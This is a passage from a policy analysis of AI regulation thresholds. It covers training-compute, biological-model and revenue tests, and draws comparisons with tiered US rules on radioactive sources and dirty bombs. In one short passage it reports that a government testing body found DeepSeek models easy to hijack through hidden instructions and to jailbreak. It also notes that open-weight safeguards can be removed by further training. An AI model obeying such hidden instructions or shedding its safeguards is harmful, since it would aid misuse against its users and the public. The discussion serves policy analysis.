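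The calculation overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because a model that misunderstands a problem may fail the same way every time. The user also needs a quick way to check the answers. A computer program can be run in seconds, while checking a biological procedure may take weeks in a laboratory. Repeated attempts are therefore likely to add more risk in hacking than in biology.

Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can improve a model by up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the top of that range is above the states' threshold. Hooker uses the same range for some methods that add computation during use. Both take the range from the same 2023 study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.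 The study is also old for a field where models that reason at length are now common.

In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to regulate AI models during use, Ansari (2026) recommends training-compute thresholds as a preliminary screen, but calls the idea that training compute determines ability "empirically false at the frontier". Few defenders of thresholds claim that compute fully determines ability. More usefully, Ansari finds that neither the EU's compute threshold nor the one in the former US executive order imposes any duty based on computation during use.

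Limited access to chips reduces some of this risk. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of computation during use, few people will have enough chips to run it that way. But most of the chips are needed for training. He says a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors to train and only a few to run.

### The line for biological models

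Some models need little compute because they do only one kind of work. Biological sequence models learn from the letters that stand for DNA or proteins, much as language models learn from text. Scientists use tools like these to predict the shapes of proteins or design drugs. Pistillo and colleagues write that the same tools could help someone create a pathogen worse than any known. According to one of their sources, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's AI chips.

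President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and none of the four current laws sets a separate threshold for biological models.

Hooker reports that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six, which puts it at about 6 × 10²³ operations. By the usual formula, a model with 100 billion parameters takes that much compute when trained on a trillion tokens:

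6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

xTrimoPGLM would have been reportable under the order. Its compute is about one seventeenth of the threshold for the EU's upper tier and less than one hundredth of the states' threshold. It does exceed the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission ordinarily treats a model as general-purpose, but that threshold is for models that generate language, images or video. A model that works only with biological sequences would normally fall outside the definition.

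The state laws would also exclude biological models. Even if California lowered its compute threshold to 10²³ operations, its law would still cover only foundation models, which are defined by broad training data and a general range of outputs. To include biological models, a legislature would have to change both the threshold and the definition.

It isn't clear that 10²³ was a good threshold either. Hooker found that xTrimoPGLM and the other models above it did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. Many more models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, so reports on harmless models might soon have outnumbered reports on dangerous ones.

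Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. A compute threshold works only if more compute reliably brings more ability, and researchers have much less evidence of this for specialised biological tools than for language models. Data quality matters more for these tools. They also take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models, so many more organisations can build them. At the price Heim and Koessler use, 10²³ operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories can afford.

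Hooker notes that models for writing code also tend to need less compute. Multilingual models, by contrast, need more compute to reach the same performance in each language, so a single threshold can put a model in the strict tier merely because it handles many languages.

### Open-weight models below the lines

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its parameters, so that anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Barnett puts the files for the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, which would be a trillion parameters at one byte per parameter. Even a model of that size may not exceed every threshold.

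Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which a small part of the model sends each token to a few groups of parameters and leaves the rest idle. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, and each token passes through only 40 billion parameters. Training it takes

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This hypothetical model falls below the threshold for the EU's upper tier and uses about one fourteenth of the compute at which the state laws apply. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold, but the chips never perform most of those operations. Hooker complained in 2024 that policies did not specify how to count compute for such models, and she recommended including the training of every expert. The smaller figure already includes that training, because it counts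 the operations each expert performed on the tokens it processed.

If the model qualified for the EU's open-source exemption, its developer would need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary in the EU, and would have no obligations in the three states.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. In October 2025, its latest models were below California's threshold, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hijacking a model means taking control of it through instructions hidden in the material it reads, and jailbreaking means getting it to answer requests it should refuse.

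However, the tests examined safeguards, while compute thresholds are meant to track ability. A model with poor safeguards may still be unable to help with a weapon, so the finding doesn't prove that California's threshold missed a model capable of catastrophe. It does show that compute leaves out one component of risk. Hooker makes the same point with two models trained with equal compute, only one of which has had safety training. The model without it is more dangerous, but a compute threshold treats them alike.

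Safeguards are also less effective once a model's weights are public. A determined user can remove the model's built-in protections through further training instead of jailbreaking it. Ansari notes that a company hosting the model can still apply its own controls, but those don't affect people who run a copy on their own machines. The developer also can't recall the model, because nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted. An open-weight model's ability after a hostile user has modified it therefore matters most, and a test of the released version can underestimate that ability.

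### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Hooker wrote her essay while she was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. The company used her work in a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, which warned that thresholds could divert safety staff from existing risks. Cohere makes language models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, but that doesn't affect whether her technical objections are right.

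Hooker's main objection is that nobody can say what becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Scaling laws predict a model's loss quite well, but a regulator needs to know when a model will gain a particular dangerous ability. Some abilities are fairly predictable. Hooker cites work in which the performance of code-writing models followed a regular pattern as compute grew by ten orders of magnitude. Other abilities develop erratically, and researchers often base their predictions on fewer than a hundred models, because each additional data point requires training another model. In her view, no government has justified choosing these thresholds over higher or lower ones.

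She also objects to any fixed threshold in a field that changes this quickly. The relationship between compute and performance may look quite different in ten years, whereas the distribution of birth weights will look much the same, which is why doctors can use a fixed weight to decide which babies need extra care. She would use a relative threshold instead, based on an index of several measures, so that regulators examine the models that look riskiest each year.

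Some harms also appear in models far smaller than those the thresholds cover. Hooker cites research on such models in which the larger ones produced more toxic text and were more likely to leak private information from their training data. This is a weaker objection to the four laws, because they use compute mainly to identify catastrophic or systemic risks. Heim and Koessler agree that privacy and copyright rules should apply regardless of a model's training compute, and that rules against discrimination should depend on how people use the model.

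One of her criticisms is now out of date. In July 2024 she wrote that no deployed model met the US executive order's general threshold and that the EU's would affect only a handful. Within a year, at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By October 2025, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins, outside analysts thought that a few had passed the order's threshold of 10²⁶. Even so, the thresholds may still be set at the wrong level.

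### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker judges compute thresholds against a purpose they aren't meant to serve. They propose using compute only as an initial filter, followed by tests and risk assessments. Cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. Exceeding a compute threshold can justify requiring a developer to notify the regulator and test the model. If it also triggers burdensome precautions, the developer should be able to drop them when tests show they are unnecessary.

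One of the strongest arguments Pistillo and colleagues make for compute thresholds is that developers know before training that a model will exceed the threshold. They can therefore protect it against theft during training, when a law based on the finished model's abilities would not yet apply. Pistillo and colleagues add that an outsider can check a compute figure without access to the model, while testers need extensive access, which developers have often refused to give.

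Heim and Koessler also argue that developers can't easily get around a compute threshold, because cutting compute makes a model worse. That holds for a given design and training method, but as methods improve, the same compute buys more ability. They regard this as gradual progress and not as circumvention, which is fair to the developers, but it doesn't make the resulting small model any safer. (A developer could also keep a model below a threshold on purpose, and that would add to the number of dangerous models the law misses.)

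In 2024, they forecast that gains from improvements made after the main training run would remain limited. Some of these techniques work better on large models, so large models may keep their lead even as small ones improve. They thought the techniques were unlikely to let a model match one trained with a hundred or a thousand times more compute. They also recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, partly because fine-tuning used so little by comparison. The EU and California count later training as well, which is the safer choice if its share of compute grows.

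A compute threshold could still be useful even if small models keep getting more dangerous. If new abilities usually appear first in the models trained with the most compute, a threshold that makes developers test those models lets governments learn what smaller ones may be able to do a year or two later. But this warning helps only if governments use the time to strengthen defences or extend the law to smaller models. They also can't rely on it for specialised biological models, whose abilities may never appear first in a large general model.

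Hooker accepts that compute could be one part of an index, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that some low-compute models may pose significant risks. The remaining dispute is over how many dangerous models fall below the thresholds, and whether another measure would identify them without losing the advantages of compute.

### What evidence would decide between them

The most direct test would be to examine models on both sides of a threshold with the same methods. Evaluators would have to fine-tune each model, give it tools and allow it many attempts, as a determined user would. If dangerous abilities turned up almost entirely above the threshold, Heim and Koessler would be right that compute is a good first filter. If they were common below it, Hooker's case would be much stronger.

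The sample would have to be large. If evaluators tested 60 randomly chosen models below the threshold and found no dangerous abilities, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the models below it were dangerous. Among 1,000 such models, nearly 50 could still be dangerous. It would make sense to test the strongest open-weight models and the biological models separately, since a random sample might include very few of them.

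Evaluators could also record when a model above the compute threshold first passes a test for a dangerous ability, and how long it takes before a model below the threshold passes the same test. Governments would have time to respond if the delay were two years or more, but very little if it were six months. Regulators would find these measurements more useful than another general estimate of algorithmic progress, because the delay may differ between hacking and biology.

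A compute threshold for biological models would need its own evidence. Researchers could train the same type of model with increasing amounts of compute and see whether performance on safe test tasks rises steadily. If it does, a separate threshold might work, although researchers would still have to find out how much compute makes a model dangerous. If performance depends mostly on the training data, a compute threshold would be unsuitable at any level.

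An alternative measure also has to miss fewer dangerous models than compute does when both are used to select the same number of models for strict duties. To test this, evaluators would select, say, 50 models with each measure and count the dangerous ones left out. Hooker's index might well miss fewer than compute. But parts of it would depend on tests of finished models, so regulators would lose the chance to act before or during training.

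The current laws will produce little of this evidence, because they require tests and risk assessments only for models above the thresholds. For models below the thresholds, regulators depend on developers who volunteer information and on public bodies that choose to examine the models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek.

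## Radioactive materials: a threshold built on one kind of harm

Compute thresholds are hard to defend because nobody can say how much harm a given number of operations makes possible. Regulators of radioactive materials know roughly how much of each substance would injure a person, and they based their tiers on that amount. The United States still ended up with a coverage gap, because radioactive materials can cause harms other than injury to people close to them.

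Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and companies use them to sterilise equipment and find flaws in welds. Security officials worry that terrorists could put the same material in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives.

### How the categories work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, sorts sources into five categories. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) presents them as a ranking by risk, so that regulators can match their controls to the danger. A source's category depends on the ratio

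**A / D.**

A is the source's activity, the number of its atoms that decay each second, measured in becquerels. D is the danger value of the substance, roughly the smallest activity that could permanently injure someone who handled it or stayed near it. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) gives the ranges for the first three categories, all of which count as dangerous.

| Category | A / D | Possible harm to someone in contact with it | US security rules |
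|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Permanent injury or death | Strict |
| 2 | 10 to just under 1,000 | Permanent injury or death | Strict |
| 3 | 1 to just under 10 | Permanent injury or death | Lighter |
| 4 and 5 | Below 1 | Permanent injury unlikely | Lighter |

In 1987, two people in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart an abandoned medical machine that contained 1,400 curies of caesium-137. One curie is 37 billion becquerels (37 GBq), so A was 51,800 GBq. Ionactive's *6. Sealed source category and the 'D' value*, a guide by a radiation-safety training firm, puts D for caesium-137 at 100 GBq. The ratio was therefore

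51,800 / 100 = 518,

which puts the source in Category 2.

Four people died and 20 went to hospital, which is the kind of harm the danger value measures. It doesn't measure the contamination of 85 houses, the 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste the accident left, or the need to monitor 112,000 people for exposure.

### The American line between Categories 2 and 3

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares responsibility for these materials with 40 states. Its strict security rules, known as Part 37, cover only Categories 1 and 2. Holders must check the backgrounds of staff with unescorted access, be able to detect and respond to a theft, and coordinate with local police. They must also report their radioactive sources to a national registry.

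The NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* says that holders of Category 3 sources must secure them in storage, watch them in use, keep an inventory and report losses and thefts. They don't have to investigate staff or report to the registry. Part 37 applies once the ratio reaches 10, so a source with a ratio of 9.9 falls under these lighter rules.

The IAEA's categories didn't require the NRC to put the line there. An international expert told GAO that IAEA guidance includes security measures for Category 3 and was surprised that the American rules add none.

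### GAO's objection

The NRC judges how bad a dirty bomb would be by two effects of radiation. Prompt fatalities are deaths within a few months of exposure. Deterministic health effects are injuries, such as irreversible skin damage, that follow directly from a large enough dose. In January 2005 the commissioners told their staff not to develop separate standards for contaminated land or economic loss. A federal task force chaired by the NRC recommended in 2010 that the agency consider economic losses too, and NRC staff reviewed the question after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. The commissioners kept their criteria, although the NRC's 2014 guidance describes dirty bombs as "weapons of mass disruption" that would kill few people through radiation.

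GAO and the National Academies of Sciences brought together 18 experts in July 2018, including regulators, users of radioactive material and economists. The experts "generally" agreed that the NRC's two criteria were of limited value and that the agency should also consider economic damage and deaths during evacuations. GAO did not count votes, and used "generally" to mean that several experts made the point, the evidence was sound and nobody contradicted it with specific evidence.

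GAO's other evidence came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, which modelled two dirty bombs in New York City. One contained a Category 1 quantity of a radioactive material and the other a Category 3 quantity.

| Estimated consequence | Category 1 | Category 3 | Category 3 as a share of Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to the US economy | $30 billion | $24 billion | 80% |
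| People evacuated | 195,000 | 102,000 | 52% |
| Deaths caused by the evacuation | 1,500 | 800 | 53% |
| People relocated | 14,000 | 12,000 | 86% |
| Prompt deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 | – |

For the same material, a Category 1 quantity has more than 100 times the activity of a Category 3 quantity. Yet Sandia estimates that a bomb made with the smaller quantity would cause only a fifth less economic loss. Prompt deaths, the NRC's first criterion, are zero in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. One expert concluded that the NRC's criteria would hardly justify strict rules for Categories 1 and 2 either.

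Sandia's figures are rough. It modelled one scenario for each quantity and gave no range of uncertainty. It had less time for the Category 3 study and scaled some results from the earlier one. The evacuation deaths are extrapolated from Fukushima. One expert thought costs might be higher in other cities, because New York has good response plans and many buildings whose facades are easy to replace. Even so, the errors would have to be enormous to justify the NRC's threshold. If economic loss were proportional to activity, the Category 3 bomb would cost less than $300 million, and Sandia's estimate would be more than 80 times too high.

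The finding doesn't apply to every Category 3 source, because some materials disperse more easily or are harder to clean off buildings. Several experts wanted stricter rules only for those materials.

Contamination can also be expensive without a bomb. FEDagent's *GAO Wants Congress to Force NRC to Act on “Dirty Bomb” Recommendations* describes a 2019 leak at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, which GAO later cited. The leak caused $156 million in damage, disrupted more than 80 research programmes and closed a building for almost two years.

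### The NRC's reply

The NRC objected that risk has three parts (threat, vulnerability and consequences) and that GAO had looked only at consequences. It said Sandia's scenarios were improbable, did not account for existing protection and had not gone through a formal review. In 2017, an NRC working group had found no evidence of anyone trying to steal Category 3 quantities for an attack. The NRC also says it considers whether a new security rule would make medical treatment harder to get or impede inspections of bridges and roads.

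GAO answered that the NRC itself accepts there is a credible general threat. It added that every GAO audit of these materials had found weaknesses in the controls. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which helps sites protect their sources, told GAO that NRC staff had commented on Sandia's assumptions before the first study.

The NRC is right that estimates of damage can't show by themselves that a rule is worth its cost. If an attack with a Category 3 quantity were a tenth as likely as one with a Category 1 quantity, the expected economic loss would be about a twelfth as large, and lighter rules might be reasonable. Outsiders can't check how likely each attack is, because information about threats is usually classified. But the NRC's argument doesn't justify leaving economic loss and evacuation deaths out of the consequences, because the likelihood of an attack doesn't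 depend on which of its effects the NRC counts.

### Quantities that add up

Three sources with a ratio of 4 each are in Category 3. Together they have a ratio of 12, which is a Category 2 quantity. The NRC's *Appendix A to Part 37* deals with this through a "sum of fractions". The holder divides the total activity of each substance at a location by that substance's threshold and adds up the results. For Category 2, the strict rules apply if

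**A₁/T₁ + A₂/T₂ + … ≥ 1,**

where T is the Category 2 threshold for each substance. The three sources each come to 0.4 of the threshold, so their sum is 1.2 and Part 37 applies.

The result depends on which sources the holder has to add together. Under guidance from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), sources count as one holding if breaching a single physical barrier, such as a storeroom door, would give access to all of them. GAO found in 2019 that some companies kept several Category 3 quantities at one facility without having to follow the strict rules, even though the quantities together reached Category 2. The NRC replied that it had already considered the issue and was clarifying its guidance.

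The same problem can arise when material is sold. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) found that a buyer could accumulate a Category 2 quantity by buying several Category 3 quantities. GAO recommended that the NRC add Category 3 sources to the national registry, require sellers to confirm a buyer's licence with the authorities, and consider on-site security reviews for unknown applicants.

### What the NRC has done since

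The NRC adopted one of those three recommendations. Since 2019 its guidance has required officials to visit every unknown applicant in person before issuing a licence, including applicants for Category 3 quantities.

In 2021 the commissioners told staff to draft a rule on Category 3 sources that would not add them to the registry. The draft would have required anyone transferring a Category 3 quantity to confirm the recipient's licence through the NRC's verification system or with the authority that issued it. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two. The NRC dropped the rule the following month, and its notice in the Federal Register (2024) said only that the Commission had been "unable to reach a decision".

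GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the NRC had yet to implement 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012. Two other federal bodies, the National Nuclear Security Administration and an office of the Department of Homeland Security, do consider economic damage, so they have set up programmes to protect material that the NRC's rules leave vulnerable. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to count economic damage and to track all Category 3 sources. A bill that would do this was introduced in the House in February 2025 and was still in committee a year later.

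The NRC had not changed its position on GAO's criticism by 2026. GAO reports that in April 2025 the NRC still saw no technical basis for revisiting its criteria. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the NRC's chairman, says that the NRC had not implemented any of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025.

The NRC has instead proposed loosening the strict tier, as part of a wholesale revision of its regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), published in April, would no longer require holders to check every week that Category 2 material is still there or to reinvestigate staff every ten years. The NRC justifies dropping reinvestigations on the grounds that none has ever led a holder to withdraw someone's access. Holders would also have to coordinate with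 the police every three years instead of every year, unless changes at the site made the material more vulnerable. The proposal would make the two tiers more alike without adding any security to Category 3. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), lists 27 October 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

On 5 October 2026 the NRC also proposed increasing the quantities that people can hold without a specific licence. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) explains that the new limits would come from a table the NRC wrote to decide which containers need a warning label. The NRC considers that table a better guide to risk. But its figures come from dose limits and assumptions about exposure, so they too measure harm to people near the material.

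### Choosing the harm in an AI law

A threshold based on one kind of harm can be a poor guide to another. The NRC's line separates sources fairly well by how badly they could injure someone who handled them, but much less well by how much damage they could do to a city. An AI compute threshold can fail in the same way if a harm nearly stops growing with compute well below the threshold. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can already write fraudulent messages that fool most people, and ten times the compute makes it only slightly more persuasive. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then separate two models that are almost equally useful to a fraudster, even if only the larger one could help design a weapon.

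The kind of harm a law targets also affects what developers examine once a model is in the strict tier. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only very large single incidents, so it would leave out thousands of small frauds.

The NRC has an easier remedy than AI legislators do. It could keep measuring activity and set a second danger value for each substance, based on how much land a given amount could contaminate. The federal task force took a step in this direction in 2010 when it defined a significant dirty bomb by the area it would contaminate and the resulting dose. Legislators can't do the same with training compute, so those worried about fraud would have to choose another proxy or require tests for fraud.

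### Which AI totals are worth counting

A limit per licence or per item needs a check on the total. California's law checks the total for a single model by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training. The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify a model may not count modifications together. Suppose a model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and three companies modify it one after another, each using 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each stays below the limit of 2 × 10²⁵, so if the Commission assesses every modification separately, none of them becomes a provider. Together they add 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as the original training used. A sum of fractions, which adds up each company's share of the limit, would give 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, and the total would pass 1 with the second company.

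Adding up the compute of separate models would make less sense. Radioactivity is additive, so two sources with a ratio of 6 have the same total activity as one with a ratio of 12. Twelve models trained with 10²⁵ operations each have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total, but they may have learned much the same things and may all be less capable than a single model trained with the full amount. A law that counted the total would put their developer in the states' frontier tier even if none of its models belonged there.

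A thousand copies of one model working together can attempt far more than a single copy, yet all four laws count the training compute once, however many copies are running. A registry could help with copies that run in a few large data centres, but would be much less useful for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded a model can copy it again without telling anyone. By contrast, officials can follow a radioactive source from owner to owner because it is in only one place at a time.

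## Revenue and size tests

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and also had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because a company's revenue can change while its model stays the same, the duties that apply to the developer can change too. The NRC's strict rules for large radioactive sources, by comparison, apply regardless of the owner's finances.

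### What a second condition does

Every developer that passes both tests has passed the compute test. Adding a revenue test can therefore shrink the strict tier or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it, whatever amount the legislature chooses:

**(compute > 10²⁶ and revenue > $500 million) ⊆ (compute > 10²⁶).**

The added test can remove false positives, but it cannot reduce false negatives and may increase them. Whether it is worthwhile depends on which models it exempts.

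Suppose 20 companies each have one frontier model, ten of the models are dangerous, and six of the companies earn less than $500 million. If revenue has no connection with danger, about three of those six companies will have a dangerous model. The revenue test then exempts three dangerous models and three safe ones. Half the models left in the strict tier are dangerous, the same share as before, so the law covers fewer models without targeting dangerous ones any better. If only one of the six companies had a dangerous model, nine of the remaining 14 models would be dangerous, and the test would target dangerous models better but miss one.

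Revenue may be related to risk, because a company with high revenue tends to have many customers, and a fault in a widely used model can do more damage. But the catastrophes that California's law describes include expert help with a biological weapon, and a single user is enough for that. Revenue also includes sales that have nothing to do with AI.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" at present because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, citing DeepSeek as an example. The report accepts a revenue or staff threshold where the aim is to protect start-ups. California's legislature had that aim and wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53. The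 compute test already exempts those companies, but the revenue test also releases small companies at the frontier from the heavier duties.

The revenue test will matter more as more models pass the compute threshold. Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (cited in Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*).

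### What a smaller frontier developer owes in California

SB 53 divides its duties like this:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Only developers above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Basic transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety planning | Nothing | Publish and follow a framework, review it yearly, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
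| Internal use | Nothing specific | Regular summaries of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Accidents | Report critical safety incidents | Same |
| Public statements | No materially false claims about catastrophic risk | Also no false claims about following the framework |
| Safety staff | No retaliation or gagging contracts, and clear notice of their rights | Also an anonymous reporting channel |
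| Civil penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Two published guides misstate which duties apply only to large developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers, although the statute imposes it on all frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* extends the duty to provide risk-assessment summaries to every frontier developer, although the statute imposes it only on large ones.

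A smaller developer therefore has to tell the state about a serious accident but doesn't have to look for the danger beforehand. When it reports on a new frontier model, it doesn't have to disclose whether anyone tested the model's ability to help with weapons.

### How the revenue test lags

California counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a new laboratory can raise and spend billions of dollars while its revenue is zero. Take an invented laboratory that opens in January 2027:

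| Year | What the laboratory does | Revenue that year | Revenue that counts | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Raises $4 billion and starts training a frontier model | $0 | $0 | No |
| 2028 | Releases the model | $400 million | $0 | No |
| 2029 | Releases a more capable model | $3 billion | $400 million | No |
| 2030 | Continues selling both | $5 billion | $3 billion | Yes |

The laboratory becomes a frontier developer in 2027, when it starts training. But it doesn't need a safety framework until January 2030, after it has released two frontier models and earned $3.4 billion. In Illinois, it would have another 90 days before the audit requirement began. The lag also delays a company's exit from the large developer category, so one whose sales collapse in February remains in it until the end of the year.

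The law also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same control. This stops a large technology company from escaping the strict tier by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. The law doesn't necessarily count the revenue of a company that supplies most of a laboratory's money and chips in return for a minority stake, because an affiliate must have control and the law doesn't specify what percentage of shares establishes it.

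Two independent companies might also share a training run. If each contributes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold. But California counts each developer's own computing power, so each company could argue that it is below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes to close this kind of loophole by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer.

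### Would xAI have met both tests with Grok 3?

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, almost a year before SB 53 took effect. Maldonado identifies Grok 3 as the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, so xAI would have met the compute test.

The revenue test is harder to check because xAI was privately owned and didn't publish accounts. The test would have counted xAI's 2024 revenue for the release and its 2023 revenue for any training during 2024. The company was less than two years old, and its own sales were probably below $500 million in both years.

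The affiliate rule would probably have put xAI over the threshold. Musk also controlled the social network X, formerly Twitter, which had about $5.1 billion in revenue in 2021, its last full year as a listed company. The two companies' combined revenue would have been below the threshold only if X's revenue had fallen by more than 90 percent. xAI might have disputed whether Musk's stakes amounted to "common control", but SB 53 uses "natural person" when it means only humans, which suggests that "person" alone can mean an individual or a company. On that reading, xAI would have been a large frontier developer.

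Grok 3 fell into the stricter tier because its owner had also bought X. A laboratory that trained the same model on investors' money, without a sister company like X, would have been in the lighter tier.

### The case for exempting small companies

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that a start-up has to pay for lawyers and auditors out of its product budget, while a large company already employs them. They say that imposing heavy duties on everyone would therefore leave the market to a few large companies. They reason that a company with substantial revenue can pay for compliance. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so they have an interest in sparing start-ups these duties.

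Appenzeller and Perault also think revenue is easier to assign to a company than the cost of a model. DeepSeek made one small model by training Meta's Llama on a million worked answers from its own larger model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that the total is nearly $1 billion with all the related research at both companies included. Lawmakers using a test based on training cost would have to choose a figure in that range, whereas companies already calculate their revenue for their accounts.

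In this argument, revenue is a proxy for the ability to comply, which is reasonable. It can't also be a proxy for danger, and Appenzeller and Perault don't use it as one, since their aim is to separate large companies from small ones. Even for that purpose it can mislead, as they concede, because an AI company with high sales may have spent all the money on training. They criticise the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal as too low and view more favourably a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion, 200 times California's figure.

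Small companies may need little further relief, because the compute threshold already exempts most of them, as *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, observes. For a company that did one $70 million training run a year, a framework and risk assessments costing $2 million a year (an invented figure) would add about 3 percent to the cost of training. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the worry about small firms less pressing in frontier development, where a few large actors receive large and stable investments, than in fields such as health care, where many start-ups are trying to apply AI.

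The other argument for a size test is that few officials understand frontier AI, and a smaller tier lets them study each company more closely. But any test that shrinks the tier has this advantage, including a higher compute threshold, so this isn't a reason to choose revenue in particular.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would also sort companies by size, but for a different reason. They think much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, so they would regulate mainly the company instead of relying on the features of its models. Their sample clause, which uses $1 billion as an illustrative threshold, covers any developer that spent more than that on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

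A spending test can cover a young laboratory years before a revenue test does. The invented laboratory above would be covered in 2027 if it planned to spend more than $1 billion of its $4 billion that year, three years before it counted as large in California. The maker of Model B, with $100 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ operations, might be covered too. Its final training run would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of development costs come before the final run, which would put the total at up to $1.4 billion. If most of that fell in one year, the company would exceed the threshold.

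Ball and Ramakrishnan point to dangers that testing a single model would not reveal. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages the developer's safety systems. It might also have an excellent autonomous agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together.

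If a rule applies to companies, regulators also don't have to decide when a model is "new". Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a law requires a report on each new model, the regulator must decide which of these changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they find in any model or system, and disclose major decisions between reports.

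They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its carelessness can make a sound financial product risky overnight. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each product.

The framework in California's law covers company practices such as cybersecurity and internal governance, but only for frontier models, so it could leave out a smaller model such as Model A. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company that spent enough would have to consider the risks of Model A along with those of its other activities.

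Appenzeller and Perault would object to the spending test because they don't want the law to treat a start-up like a large company merely for spending a lot on training. The two pairs disagree about how to treat a company with a billion dollars of investors' money and few customers. Such a company hardly needs lighter duties if their purpose is to spare companies that can't afford compliance, but it may deserve them if the purpose is to help newcomers catch up with the market leaders.

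The California working group's warning about DeepSeek applies to any threshold based on the developer. A test of AI spending does avoid another problem the group raised, which is that company-wide measures cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The group also worried about laws that let each company decide whether it is covered, because many companies had decided that an earlier New York rule on AI didn't apply to them. A spending test could have the same problem, because outsiders would find it hard to check a private company's research budget.

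Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider whether a developer could evade the threshold by splitting its research among several companies, each below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate models far behind the frontier if those models become able to help people make biological weapons. They maintain that the leading developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose additional risks.

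### Silicon Valley Bank

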